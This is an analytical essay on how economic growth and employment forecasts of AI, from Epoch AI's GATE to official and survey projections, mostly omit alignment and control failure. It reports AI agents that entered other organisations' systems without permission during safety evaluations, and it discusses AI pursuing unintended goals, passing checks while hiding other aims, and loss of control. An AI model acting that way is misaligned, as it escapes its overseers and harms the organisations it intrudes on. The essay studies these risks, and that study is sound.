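*GATE* (2025) describes Epoch AI's model of the world economy, which runs until AI can do every economically useful task. The model links spending on computer chips and AI research to the share of tasks that AI can do, and that share to world output. A larger economy can then invest more in AI, which automates more tasks.

The central assumption is that AI systems trained with more computing power can do a larger share of human work. Below a certain amount of computing power the share stays at its starting level, f₀. Above the amount T, AI can do everything. In between, the share rises in a straight line with each tenfold increase in computing power:

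**share of tasks AI can do = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log C − log T + Δ) / Δ**

C is the computing power used for training, adjusted for better software and for letting systems run longer on a problem. Δ is the number of tenfold increases in C over which the share of tasks AI can do rises from its starting level to 100 percent. Logarithms are to base 10. By default, the starting share is about 10 percent, full automation needs 10^36.5 operations, and the share starts to rise about six tenfold increases earlier. Halfway through the rise, at 10^33.5 operations, AI can therefore do 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.5, or 55 percent, of tasks.

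The next step turns computing power into workers. If matching one person at a task takes a certain amount of computing power, ten times that amount provides ten "digital workers". Adding them to the human workers gives the total labour on the task:

**labour on a task = human workers + digital workers**

In Epoch AI's equation, a digital worker is a perfect replacement for a human one. A more cautious modeller could multiply the number of digital workers by a reliability factor, which would be 1 if they did everything asked of them, 0.8 if a fifth of their work was useless, and negative if they did more harm than good. Omitting this factor, as Epoch AI does, is equivalent to fixing it at 1.

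A single imaginary decision-maker, the benevolent social planner, then directs the whole economy. The planner decides how much the world consumes and invests, how much computing power goes into training new systems, and which tasks the digital workers do, in order to maximize the average household's lifetime satisfaction from consumption. Economists often use such a planner to avoid modeling competing firms. In a model of AI, using a planner also assumes that control succeeds, because the digital workers do whatever tasks the planner assigns and have no other goals.

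Korinek and Suh, in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), also rank tasks by complexity and let machines take over the simpler ones first. They focus mainly on wages, which eventually collapse if the complexity of human work has a limit, because AI reaches it, but can keep rising if enough harder work always remains. *GATE* describes the link between computing power and the automation of ever more complex tasks as a core assumption the two models share. But complexity is a poor guide to what people can safely delegate. Opening a dam's floodgates may be simple, yet the operator might keep a person in charge of it long after AI could do it, because a mistake could flood a town.

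### What Epoch AI discloses

The GATE paper discusses its limitations under seven headings, including missing data on AI training, the lack of competing firms, and the simplified treatment of how workers change jobs. It mentions rules that might stop AI from replacing judges or lawyers, but does not mention misaligned systems, misuse or loss of control.

In its online documentation, Epoch AI describes the results as "conditional forecasts" that depend on the model's structure and settings, and says they are likely to be poor near full automation and beyond. This is better guidance than many forecasters give. But Epoch AI never states there that the forecasts also depend on the AI systems staying under control, so a reader who went through every listed assumption would still miss that one.

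Users can add uncertainty, but only about how many tasks AI will ever be able to do. In one example, investors initially see a 50 percent chance that automation stops at half of all tasks, a 30 percent chance that it stops at four-fifths, and a 20 percent chance that it reaches all of them. They update these estimates as AI improves. Uncertainty makes them invest less because they could spend heavily on a technology that stalls, and a disappointing return is the worst outcome they consider.

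Another option in the model accounts for the benefits of AI research that companies cannot keep for themselves, which lead them to invest too little. In a generally admiring review published by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub points out that the model omits the risks this research creates for outsiders, including "the potential for the loss of control of weapons and biohazards". Because companies do not bear all of these risks themselves, he observes, slowing development could be good for society. He suggests that the paper mention this if it doesn't already.

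Some readers outside economics noticed the same omission. The blog post *On Not Feeling the AGI* notes that the model ignores "the chance we lose control or all die", though its main objection is that the model leaves out regulatory, legal and social obstacles.

The omission limits the model's use in evaluating policy. The GATE paper suggests that users cap large training runs to simulate regulation of advanced AI. In the default model, the planner has already chosen the best possible path, so a cap can only leave the outcome unchanged or make it worse. A simulation would therefore show any growth lost to a safety rule but put the rule's benefit at zero, however dangerous the systems were.

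### Explosive growth and its sceptics

Epoch AI's launch post, *GATE* (2025), reports that automation raises growth to between 2 and 20 times its recent average of about 3 percent a year, and advises against treating the figures as precise predictions. The upper part of that range is explosive growth, which economists usually define as more than 30 percent a year.

Output depends on labour and capital. People can build more machines quickly, but the human workforce grows slowly, so eventually there are too few people to operate the extra machines. If AI can replace workers, people can also add labour by building more AI. Both inputs then grow together, and each year's output can be invested in more of both.

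Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, were surprised by how early growth accelerates in GATE. Growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of tasks, and explosive growth requires automating 50 to 70 percent. They consider the model's default result, 23 percent growth in 2027, extremely unlikely, so they switched on three options that slow the economy down: uncertain investors, companies that cannot capture all the benefits of their research, and workers who cannot change jobs. Growth was still 12 percent with 40 percent of tasks automated, about as fast as the fastest-growing East Asian economies grew in the twentieth century.

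According to Potlogea and Ho, sceptics reply that real economies contain more bottlenecks, including slow adoption, the need for robots to do physical work, and the market power of AI companies. Some AI researchers make the opposite criticism, that the model leaves out a rapid cycle of AI systems improving their own software. Both groups disagree with Epoch AI about how fast AI will increase output. As Potlogea and Ho describe them, neither objection concerns whether people would still control the AI systems.

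Alignment appears in the debate as a possible obstacle to growth. *Explosive growth from AI automation*, a 2023 review by Erdil and Besiroglu, includes alignment problems among nine arguments against rapid growth, alongside regulation and production bottlenecks. Treating alignment this way is reasonable when the question is whether growth will be explosive, but, like assuming a low adoption rate, it accounts only for failures that people notice in time. If companies deploy the systems and lose control of them later, growth could be explosive for several years before the damage begins.

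Control matters even more in models where AI speeds up research. Korinek and colleagues say their own model cannot produce the explosive, research-driven acceleration in a 2026 paper by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek. In their model's extreme scenario, the economy's stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger by 2030 than it would be without AI, because research still depends on physical work and new ideas take decades to accumulate. In a faster research cycle, each generation of AI would help design the next, and people would have to keep control through every handover. With an independent 98 percent chance of success each time, they would have about an 82 percent chance of still being in control after ten generations.

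### Why control matters more when AI does more

Control matters even in forecasts of small effects, but losing it has greater consequences when AI does more work alone. That amount of work is the product of three of Korinek and colleagues' inputs: the share of tasks AI affects, how often people use it for them, and how often it works without a person. AI does about 2 percent of the economy's work alone in the modest scenario, 9 percent in the substantial one and 27 percent in the extreme one. In the modest scenario, a firm whose AI system failed could usually find people who still did the same work. In the extreme scenario, employment in office and professional jobs has fallen by more than a fifth since mid-2026, and some of the people who could have taken over will have left the occupation.

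The skills that make AI productive also make it more dangerous if people misuse it or it pursues the wrong goals. A system that can do most of a software engineer's job can probably do much of an attacker's job as well. One that can manage a company's purchasing and accounts without help has the access it would need to divert money. Failures won't necessarily become more likely as AI improves, because more capable AI could also help people detect attacks and check the work of other systems, but the failures that do happen can cause more damage.

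Epoch AI assumes that the most advanced systems perform every automated task, because this simplifies the model and has little effect on growth. If AI were deployed this way, the risk would be much greater and failures could be harder to contain, since one flaw could affect all the automated work in the world at once.

The bottlenecks that hold back growth would also worsen the losses from a fault. In GATE, tasks depend on one another, so plentiful labour on some cannot make up for a shortage on others. Suppose all tasks start with the same amount of labour, and a fault removes 90 percent of the labour from a tenth of them. With the default settings, world output falls by about 26 percent if nobody can move workers to fill the gap. Weighting the lost labour by its share of the economy, the method used for gains in the task-based estimates, would give a loss of only about 6 percent. This hypothetical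 example uses Epoch AI's production equation.

Control also determines who benefits. Since nearly all the extra output in the extreme scenario is income from capital, people gain only if they own the machines or can tax those who do. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP would keep office and professional workers' income at the level it would have reached without AI and still leave everyone else more than 20 percent better off. That transfer requires a government able to collect it. If control gradually passed to AI systems, or to a small group using them, the economy might still be a third larger while most people had no claim on the increase.

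A larger gain can justify a larger risk, so none of this proves that rapid growth would be a bad bet. But forecasters can't apply a failure probability suited to the modest scenario to the extreme one, because the chance of failure and the size of the loss may both change along with the gain.

### Can a scenario leave failure out?

Korinek and colleagues defend their omissions by saying that every model isolates a few key forces and leaves out others that may matter. Economics usually makes progress this way. They also want inputs that researchers can measure, such as how many firms use AI and how long displaced workers take to find work, and nobody can measure the probability of a catastrophe in the same way.

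Omitting a force from the scenarios is defensible when it matters about equally in all of them. An ordinary recession could reduce GDP in all three, so leaving it out would not much change how they compare. Alignment or control failure is different because it probably depends on the inputs that distinguish the scenarios: how capable AI is, how widely people use it and how often it works alone. Leaving it out makes the extreme scenario look better relative to the modest one than it should. This matters because, according to the paper, the scenarios are meant to make the consequences of different assumptions comparable.

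The measurement argument is also weaker for partial failures, because companies can record how often AI systems make serious mistakes, how much time employees spend checking them and what incidents cost. These figures would be imperfect, but so are several numbers already in the model. For example, the model assumes a speed at which growing occupations advertise jobs, which the authors say nobody can yet estimate precisely. A sixth input for reliability would fit the approach and would not require estimating the probability of extinction.

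Peter McCrory, who co-wrote the paper, told Axios that the scenarios are valuable partly because they help with planning, since people can influence which future happens. Planners usually want at least one scenario in which things go badly wrong. The extreme scenario includes mass unemployment, but its economy is rich enough to compensate everyone who loses out.

The defence is weaker for Epoch AI's model, because its planner calculates what the world *should* do. In the default simulation, the best level of investment in AI for 2025 is $25 trillion, compared with commitments of about $500 billion for the largest real project. Potlogea and Ho take this as some evidence that the world is investing too little, and add in parentheses that the harm AI development does to others also has to be weighed. That harm should be part of the calculation. A planner who expected some of the digital workers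 to cause damage would invest less, or spend part of the money on controlling them, but the model does not show how much less.

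## Official economic and employment projections

Governments use official projections to plan budgets, and central banks use them to set interest rates, so an assumption in one can directly affect policy. In the latest projections, AI raises output in two ways. Spending on chips, software and data centres adds to GDP immediately, and higher productivity adds to it later, as firms learn to use the technology. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) describes how researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis measure this spending by adding up computing equipment, software, research and development, and data centre construction. Building a data centre adds the same amount to GDP whether the AI systems inside it later behave well or badly.

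### AI in the baseline

The Congressional Budget Office expects US growth to average 1.8 percent a year from 2027 to 2036 (*The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides*, 2026). It expects faster productivity growth from generative AI to partly offset slow growth in the labour force. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, puts AI's contribution to the projection at 0.1 percentage points a year from 2026 to 2036. Over ten years that would make the economy about 1 percent larger, which falls between Acemoglu's estimate for productivity and Penn Wharton's.

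CBO also publishes a rule of thumb for how much the deficit grows if productivity growth is a tenth of a percentage point slower than projected. AI accounts for about that much of the projected growth, so this also shows roughly what it would cost the budget if AI added nothing. The rule does not cover a case in which AI damages existing output.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) puts more emphasis on investment. In July 2026 it described AI spending as a cushion against the higher energy prices caused by conflict in the Middle East, as Asoodani (2026) reported in *AI investment cushions global economy against war shocks, says IMF*. Its *World Economic Outlook* (2026), published in April, presents productivity gains from AI as a possible route to faster growth after the war.

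The OECD's December 2026 outlook projects global growth of 3.2 percent in 2026 and 3.3 percent in each of the next two years, supported by AI investment and trade in AI-related goods. Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026) reports that the OECD also thinks AI could raise growth by more than projected. Wider and more intensive use could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points to annual productivity growth. So far, fewer than 10 percent of people use AI every day, and most firms that have adopted it have not reorganised their work around it.

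Federal Reserve policymakers publish projections for growth, unemployment, inflation and interest rates, with no separate line for AI. Economists at the regional Fed banks discuss it in more detail. The St. Louis Fed's *Can AI Optimism Raise Inflation?* describes a model in which people expect AI to make the economy more productive and start spending before it does. Inflation rises more if the Fed does not raise interest rates in response. The economists also consider what happens if the expected productivity gains never arrive, but their model does not include AI that causes damage.

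### Downside risks and their numbers

Forecasters at the IMF and OECD worry most that AI will earn too little. In January 2026 the IMF calculated that a fall in AI investment and technology shares could take 0.4 percentage points off global growth that year, according to The Financial News (2026). PYMNTS's *IMF Sees Threat to World Economy if AI Falls Short* describes how investors would lower their expectations of AI's productivity gains, companies would cut investment, and share prices would drop abruptly. Hale's (2026) *Lack of promised profit could tank the global economy* reports that the IMF was still warning about disappointing AI profits in October.

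The OECD has a similar scenario, in which energy prices stay high and share prices fall. Global growth would be 0.7 percentage points lower in 2027 and 0.6 points lower in 2028, according to The News International's *OECD flags two major threats to the world’s economy* (2026). The OECD combines the two shocks, so the figures do not show how much of the lost growth comes from falling AI shares.

Unusually, the December outlook also quantifies AI failure. Feng (2026), in *全球经济面临哪些AI风险？* ("What AI risks does the global economy face?"), describes a box in which the OECD discusses AI agents that gained internet access during safety evaluations in 2026 and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Alongside malfunctions and deliberate misuse, the OECD lists a separate source of risk in AI systems that pursue a goal in ways their developers did not foresee. It adds that agents can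 make the problem worse because they work with real passwords and tools, and their behaviour is hard to predict or monitor.

The OECD estimates that one serious AI failure could cost the United States between $11 billion and $85 billion. The scenarios range from a fault in AI built into commercial software to an AI-driven attack on critical infrastructure. US GDP is roughly $30 trillion, so the loss would be between 0.04 and 0.3 percent of a year's output. The OECD is less sure about indirect effects. Cyber incidents at banks can lead customers to withdraw deposits and banks to lend less, but nobody yet knows whether AI incidents would do the same.

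| Institution | AI in the baseline | AI-related loss with a number |
|---|---|---|
| CBO | Slightly faster productivity growth | None specific to AI in its growth projection |
| IMF | Strong investment, with productivity gains possible later | 0.4 points off global growth in 2026 if AI investment and technology shares fall |
| OECD | Strong investment and trade | 0.7 points off global growth in 2027 if shares fall and energy stays expensive; $11 billion to $85 billion for one serious AI failure in the United States |

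The losses in the market scenario are much larger. Feng also cites a Bloomberg analyst's estimate that a 20 percent fall in US shares, combined with a pause in data centre investment, would cost the world 1.3 percent of GDP, or $1.6 trillion. At the same rate, the OECD's 0.7 points would be about $860 billion, ten times its most expensive AI failure. This helps explain why forecasters give share prices more attention. But it compares a worldwide slump with a single incident in one country, and several incidents could happen in the same year.

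The two risks also respond differently to progress in AI. If the technology disappoints, investors lose money, but firms have less reason to put it in charge of anything important. A forecaster who models only that case therefore covers the future in which loss of control would probably do the least harm. The risks can also combine, since a serious incident could cause AI shares to fall.

None of the loss figures in the table comes with a probability. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) explains that probabilities are hard to estimate for AI failures because there is little history to learn from, models change quickly, and their behaviour in tests does not always predict their behaviour in use. It suggests that governments concentrate on making society less vulnerable instead of trying to predict each harm. This is sensible advice for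 regulators, but forecasters can still estimate a loss. The IMF and OECD publish figures for a market crash without saying how likely one is, and the OECD has now done the same for AI failures.

Financial supervisors do much of the official work on AI incidents, separately from growth forecasting. In August 2026, Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system for the G20, told finance ministers that cyber risk from the most advanced AI was the "most immediate concern". He also urged firms to prepare for disruption at many companies at once (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*). In November, the European Central Bank warned that AI could make attacks on banks cheaper and faster while defence becomes more expensive (EconoTimes, 2026, *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks*).

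Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr raised a different concern that month, that AI agents could move customers' deposits faster than banks can respond (EconoTimes, *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs*, 2026). Each agent might be doing exactly what its owner wants by withdrawing the money before others withdraw theirs. Such a bank run would involve no misalignment, loss of control or misuse, so even a forecast with a good estimate of AI failure could leave it out.

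### The Dallas Fed's extinction path

One central bank publication does include the worst outcome. In *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, a 2025 note for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Wynne and Derr plot US GDP per person from 1870 to 2024 and draw four possible paths to 2050. On the first, GDP per person keeps growing at about 1.9 percent a year, as it has through two world wars and the arrival of electricity and computers. On the second, AI adds 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth for ten years.

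The other two paths follow a technological singularity, the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and change becomes rapid and unpredictable. Richey, in *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, gives their labels as "Singularity: Benign" and "Singularity: Extinction". In the benign case, machines learn to produce everything, scarcity ends and the line shoots upwards. In the other, machines turn against people and the line drops to zero. (Strictly speaking, GDP per person has no value when there are no people, because the calculation divides zero by zero.)

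Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures* reports that the chart circulated among investors and policy specialists. Thornhill, in *Who's right about AI*, remarks that central banks rarely model the economic effects of human extinction. Richey correctly objects that neither extreme line comes from a model, and Wynne and Derr call both lines hypothetical. But forecasters who leave extinction off their charts have usually not modelled it either.

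Wynne and Derr are more open than most forecasters about what could happen, but they give none of their paths a probability. They see little evidence for putting "much weight" on either extreme and consider the 0.3-point path more reasonable. On that path, GDP per person would be only a few thousand dollars, or about 3 percent, higher in 2050. With a gain that small, the expected outcome depends heavily on what "much weight" means. A 1 percent chance of extinction would cancel about a third of the expected gain, and a chance of just under 3 percent would cancel all of it. A 0.01 percent chance would hardly affect the average.

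### What exposure measures

Employment forecasts raise a related problem, because a job disappears only if an employer is willing to let AI do the work. Many studies of AI and jobs start with the exposure of each occupation's tasks. Eloundou and colleagues, whose ratings Acemoglu used, took their tasks from O*NET, a US government database that describes what people do in about a thousand occupations. Human raters and the language model GPT-4 placed each task in one of three groups:

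- A language model would not save much time.
- A language model alone could at least halve the time without lowering the quality.
- A language model could do so with additional software.

Suppose an occupation has ten equally important tasks, with three in the first group, three in the second and four in the third. Its exposure is 30 percent if only the second group counts and 70 percent if the third counts too. Eloundou and colleagues also use a middle measure that gives the third group half weight, so the occupation's exposure is 50 percent. They estimated that about 80 percent of US workers have at least 10 percent of their tasks exposed, and about 19 percent have at least 50 percent exposed.

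These exposure ratings measure the time AI saves, usually for a worker who is still doing the job. If AI reads a patient's records first and a pharmacist can then check the prescription in two minutes instead of four, the task counts as exposed. The pharmacist spends the remaining two minutes deciding whether the AI got it right. Removing the pharmacist would save those minutes too, but then nobody would check the prescription. Writing a birthday message would get the same score if AI saved the same share of time, because the score does not account for the harm a mistake could do.

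Pizzinelli and colleagues, economists at the IMF, have tried to correct for this. They combine exposure with O*NET ratings of working conditions, such as how serious an error would be and how much responsibility a worker has for other people's health. Judges and clerical workers are both highly exposed, but judges score higher on these measures, so AI is more likely to assist than replace them. A 2024 IMF study used this approach to estimate that about 60 percent of jobs in rich countries are exposed, and that AI could benefit workers in roughly half of those.

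These ratings are a better guide to which jobs people will keep doing, but they don't measure whether AI can be trusted. They describe the job, so a judge's score stays the same whether the available AI makes one serious error in ten cases or one in a million. They also assume that society will keep wanting a person to take responsibility for serious decisions, though employers under pressure to cut costs may not always agree.

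### From exposure to employment

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects employment in each occupation ten years ahead. Its economists first project the labour force and the size of the economy. They then estimate what each industry will produce and how many workers it will need, and divide those workers among occupations. AI can change the result at several stages, but its effect on particular jobs is clearest in the last. For example, an analyst who expects software to process more insurance claims lowers the projected share of insurance workers who are claims adjusters.

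Suppose an industry grows from 100,000 workers to 110,000 while adjusters fall from 10 percent of its staff to 8 percent. The number of adjusters drops from 10,000 to 8,800, even though total employment rises. The Bureau projected that employment of claims adjusters would fall by 4.4 percent from 2023 to 2033 because of AI and other technology. It projected that employment of software developers, who are also highly exposed, would rise by 17.9 percent because demand for software would grow.

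In *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (2025), Machovec, Rieley and Rolen explain that new technology has usually changed employment gradually. The Bureau of Labor Statistics is therefore cautious about basing projections on technical capability alone, and gradual change gives firms time to discover that a system is unreliable. But an analyst who lowers the projected share of insurance adjusters, one of the paper's cases, still expects the software to work well enough for insurers to keep using it. The projections also assume full employment in the final year, meaning that nearly everyone who wants a job has one. So in the projections, AI can move people between occupations, but neither mass automation nor an AI disaster can leave the economy in a deep slump that year.

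The World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025* surveyed more than 1,000 companies that together employ over 14 million workers. It asked which trends would transform their business by 2030, which roles would grow or shrink, and how they planned to respond. It combined the answers with international employment data to project 170 million new jobs and 92 million lost jobs worldwide by 2030, a net gain of 78 million. These totals also reflect ageing populations, climate policy and other trends, so they do not isolate the effect of AI.

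Employers also told the Forum that people alone did 47 percent of tasks, machines mainly did 22 percent, and people and machines together did 30 percent. They expected the three shares to be nearly equal by 2030. About 40 percent of employers planned to cut staff where AI could automate tasks.

An employer's answer can take trust into account, unlike an exposure score, because the employer bears the consequences of using the system. The answer still reflects what a manager expects today, and a company that plans to replace its staff in 2030 presumably assumes that the system will be fit to replace them. If that assumption is wrong, the company may hire people back, or keep the system and pass the damage on to customers. The headline job figures do not distinguish between these outcomes.

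### Control as a source of jobs

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think that controlling AI and specifying what it should do will become a large part of human work as AI takes over mental tasks. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare this change to the Industrial Revolution, when machines took over much physical labour and many workers moved into operating, maintaining and monitoring them.

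They use "control" to include auditing AI systems, monitoring them for unusual behaviour, limiting their access and building ways to shut them down, as well as having a person approve every decision. They expect companies to pay for this because poorly controlled AI is bad for business, and they expect regulators to step in where that motive is too weak.

Their view reverses the usual connection between alignment and employment. If AI still needs supervision, fewer people lose their jobs, and the supervisors may prevent some failures. More people lose their jobs if it needs none, but output is also cheaper. The most dangerous case is when AI needs supervision and companies remove the supervisors anyway. Employment figures would look the same in that case as they would if AI were perfectly reliable, at least until something goes wrong.

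Other forecasters leave out the work of supervising AI. The extreme scenario from Korinek and colleagues includes no new jobs of this kind, and the digital workers in Epoch AI's forecast need no supervisors.

### How checking changes the job losses

Suppose an insurance office employs 1,000 people and AI takes over half of their work. If nobody checks it, 500 jobs disappear. If people have to check a fixed share, the number of checkers is

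**oversight jobs = jobs automated × share of the work checked × time to check ÷ time to do the work**

If the office checks 30 percent of the work, and each check takes half as long as the task, it needs 500 × 0.30 × 0.5, or 75 checkers.

| Share of AI's work checked | Time per check, compared with doing the task | Oversight jobs | Jobs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 500 |
| 10% | Half | 25 | 475 |
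| 30% | Half | 75 | 425 |
| 100% | Half | 250 | 250 |
| 100% | The same | 500 | 0 |

In the last row, the office saves no labour, so it has little reason to automate. In the other rows, checking reduces the job losses, but by less than one might expect from Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. At 30 percent, the office still loses 425 of the 500 jobs.

Oversight becomes a major employer only if AI does much more work than people did before. If lower prices triple the demand for the automated work, the office needs 225 checkers instead of 75, and the net loss is 275 jobs. For the checkers to replace all 500 lost jobs, the volume of automated work would have to grow almost sevenfold. That is possible for products such as software, where cheaper production creates new uses, but much less likely for insurance claims, because cheaper processing does not cause more accidents.

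The same arithmetic applies to the extreme scenario, in which AI does about 27 percent of the economy's work on its own. If people checked 30 percent of that work, and checking took half as long as doing it, the checking would equal about 4 percent of all the work in the economy. The scenario's unemployment rate is about 8 points higher than without AI, so oversight could employ many of the people who lost their jobs, but not all of them. Some would lack the necessary skills, and paying the checkers would reduce firms' savings.

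The result depends heavily on the share of the AI's work that people check, and good figures for it are scarce. OECD's *Agentic AI in organisations* (2026) is an early interview-based study of how organisations govern AI agents. A firm might start by checking everything, find few errors and cut back to a small sample. If the system is reliable, this saves money at little risk. But the firm would also find few errors if they were rare but serious, or if the checkers had stopped paying attention, and cutting back could then be a mistake.

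Firms could also use one AI system to check another, which would reduce oversight jobs without necessarily reducing oversight. This works best when the two systems make different mistakes. If they share a flaw, the second may approve errors that a person would have caught. People also need experience to check work well, and many get it by doing the routine tasks that AI is taking over. A company that stops hiring junior claims adjusters may have nobody qualified to supervise the software in ten years.

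## Surveys of economists and forecasters

A survey can ask people what they expect to happen, all things considered, so a respondent who thinks AI might wreck the economy can account for that in the answer even if nobody knows how to model it. The most detailed survey of this kind is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, led by Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and Otto Kuusela of the Institute.

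Besides the 69 economists, the final sample included 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy research), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the US public. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The survey took eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour. Only about 3 percent of the 4,866 experts invited completed it. The economists who completed it were less experienced and more often European than those invited, so the researchers adjusted the weights to correct for this.

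### Three levels of capability

Respondents forecast each economic outcome unconditionally, then again under three scenarios for AI capability at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI assists people and can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an expert a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take up to five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and can run a company as well as a very competent chief executive.

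| Economists' answers | Unconditional | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of the scenario | – | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Annual GDP growth, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| Annual GDP growth, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Labour force participation, 2030 | 61.0% | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% |
| Labour force participation, 2050 | 58.3% | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% |

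The forecasts in the table are medians. Labour force participation, the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6 percent in January 2025.

Economists are much less certain about the rapid scenario. Their 80 percent range for growth in the late 2040s runs from 1.0 to 7.0 percent a year, and their range for participation in 2050 runs from 45.5 to 61 percent. AI experts expect faster growth in that scenario, 5.3 percent a year, but no group's median comes close to explosive growth. Economists explained that firms adopt new technology slowly, that the population is ageing, and that power plants and data centres take years to build.

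### What the scenarios say about control

The scenarios differ in what AI can do, not in whether people can correct or stop it. The questionnaire counts a capability as achieved only if an AI system can do the job cheaply and, typically, at least as reliably as a human professional. This definition excludes much ordinary unreliability, but it still allows for a system that does well at every task people check and pursues some other goal when it gets the chance.

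The rapid scenario also describes people setting the overall direction while AI does the daily work. A respondent who takes this literally has to assume that people are still in charge at the end of 2030. The description does not cover later years, so respondents can more easily include a loss of control in their forecasts for 2050 than in those for 2030.

Respondents estimated the probability that a panel of experts would choose each of the three scenarios at the end of 2030, and the probabilities had to add up to 100 percent. None of the scenarios covers a catastrophe that leaves no experts to consult. Weighting economists' growth forecasts for the late 2040s under each scenario by these probabilities gives 2.6 percent, almost the same as their unconditional forecast of 2.5 percent. The economists therefore subtracted little for outcomes outside the three scenarios, though they could have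 allowed for failure within each one.

In one question that comes close to alignment, respondents estimate how likely experts are to agree, at the end of 2030, that leading AI systems generally carry out requests correctly, avoid obvious harms and need little oversight for most tasks. The growth questions do not depend on the answer.

The policy questions have a similar gap. One of the six proposals is a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which the government would spend about 0.4 percent of GDP a year to make AI more capable. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that economists expected it to add 0.2 percentage points to annual growth by 2030, tied for the largest effect of the six, and that 56 percent of them supported it. Respondents estimated the project's effect on growth, participation and the chances of each scenario, but the questionnaire had no question about its effect on the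 chance that alignment or control fails.

### How to enter the end of the world

The questionnaire included instructions for catastrophes. If a question no longer made sense, for example because human economic activity had ceased, respondents were to enter −100 percent for growth and zero for labour force participation, unemployment and the share of wealth owned by the richest tenth of households. Without the written explanations, the last two zeros would look like forecasts of full employment and no concentration of wealth, even if the respondent meant human extinction.

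Some answers are hard to interpret. About a quarter of superforecasters gave 0.1 percent or less as their low estimate of unemployment in 2050 under rapid progress. We can't tell from the figure alone whether they were imagining a booming economy or one with no people in it.

The written explanations show that some respondents took catastrophe seriously, but they recorded it in different ways:

- One superforecaster saw a 40 percent chance of human extinction if developers build artificial general intelligence, and a better-than-even chance that they will do so by 2050. Together these imply at least a 20 percent chance of extinction following such a development. This person entered −100 percent as the 10th percentile, the value with a one-in-ten chance that growth turns out at or below it.
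- One economist saw at least a 10 percent risk of catastrophe by 2050 and also entered −100 percent.
- Another economist wrote that a loss of control could destroy most of civilisation and so reduce growth to zero. But zero growth describes an economy that stays the same size. The same economist left major global shocks out of the 2030 forecast because they seemed unlikely.
- A second superforecaster considered that AI might run out of control when forecasting moderate progress, then assumed no catastrophes under rapid progress. The resulting forecasts for 2050 were 8.0 and 10.4 percent growth, so part of the apparent benefit of faster progress may come from leaving failure out.

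The published explanations are selected examples, so they cannot show how common each approach was. Across the whole survey, people with high growth forecasts mentioned the dangers of rapid progress more often than people with low ones. Expecting AI to have large effects could explain both the high forecasts and the concern about danger, so a high growth forecast does not imply that the forecaster considers AI safe.

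### What a median leaves out

A median is the middle outcome, with half of the probability on either side. It registers that a bad outcome is possible but not how bad it would be. Suppose a forecaster expects growth of around 3.5 percent a year, with a standard deviation of 2 points, unless a catastrophe destroys the economy. (The standard deviation measures how widely outcomes spread around the average.)

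| Chance of catastrophe | Median growth | 10th percentile | Average growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.5% | 0.9% | 3.5% |
| 5% | 3.4% | 0.3% | −1.7% |
| 9% | 3.3% | −1.1% | −5.8% |
| 10% | 3.2% | −100% | −6.9% |
| 20% | 2.9% | −100% | −17.2% |

Even a 20 percent chance of catastrophe lowers the median by only 0.6 points, and a 20 percent chance of a bad recession would lower it by the same amount. The 10th percentile looks like an ordinary slump until the chance of catastrophe reaches 10 percent, then drops to −100.

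The researchers then take a second median, across respondents, so the lower end of economists' range for rapid progress, 1.0 percent, is the median of their individual 10th percentiles. Almost half of the economists could have entered −100 percent without changing that figure.

About three-quarters of economists in the survey put their 10th percentile for growth in the late 2040s at zero or higher, even under rapid AI progress. Most of them therefore either consider an economy-ending catastrophe less than 10 percent likely or left it out of their forecasts. The survey cannot distinguish a 9 percent chance of catastrophe from no chance, although the difference greatly affects expected output.

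Medians are still a sensible choice for the headline results because a few careless or eccentric answers cannot distort them. The researchers also cite evidence that combining forecasts this way may make them more accurate.

### Capped and discarded answers

The researchers also fit a bell curve to each respondent's three growth percentiles and pool the curves into a single distribution. In principle this would show a small chance of an enormous loss, but the method handles extreme answers badly.

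The researchers cap growth at 10 percent to keep outliers from dominating the results, and they note that some experts forecast much more. The chart of the combined distribution stops at zero and shows only the total share below that point, so it does not distinguish a mild five-year slump from human extinction.

Assuming rapid AI progress, economists' combined distribution for 2050 places a 14.3 percent probability on labour force participation falling below the 45 percent floor. This may partly represent a society so rich that people choose not to work, which one economist described as AI going very well, and partly one in which nobody is left alive.

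A rough calculation suggests that the measured spread of growth forecasts also excludes or greatly reduces catastrophic answers. The economist who entered −100 percent for a bad outcome entered 20 percent for a very good one. If these are the 10th and 90th percentiles, a bell curve through them has a standard deviation of about 47 percentage points. With that curve included in full and all 64 economists weighted equally, the group's standard deviation would rise to about 8 points, but the study reports 2.2. Unless the economist later revised the answer, the study's calculation must have capped or excluded it.

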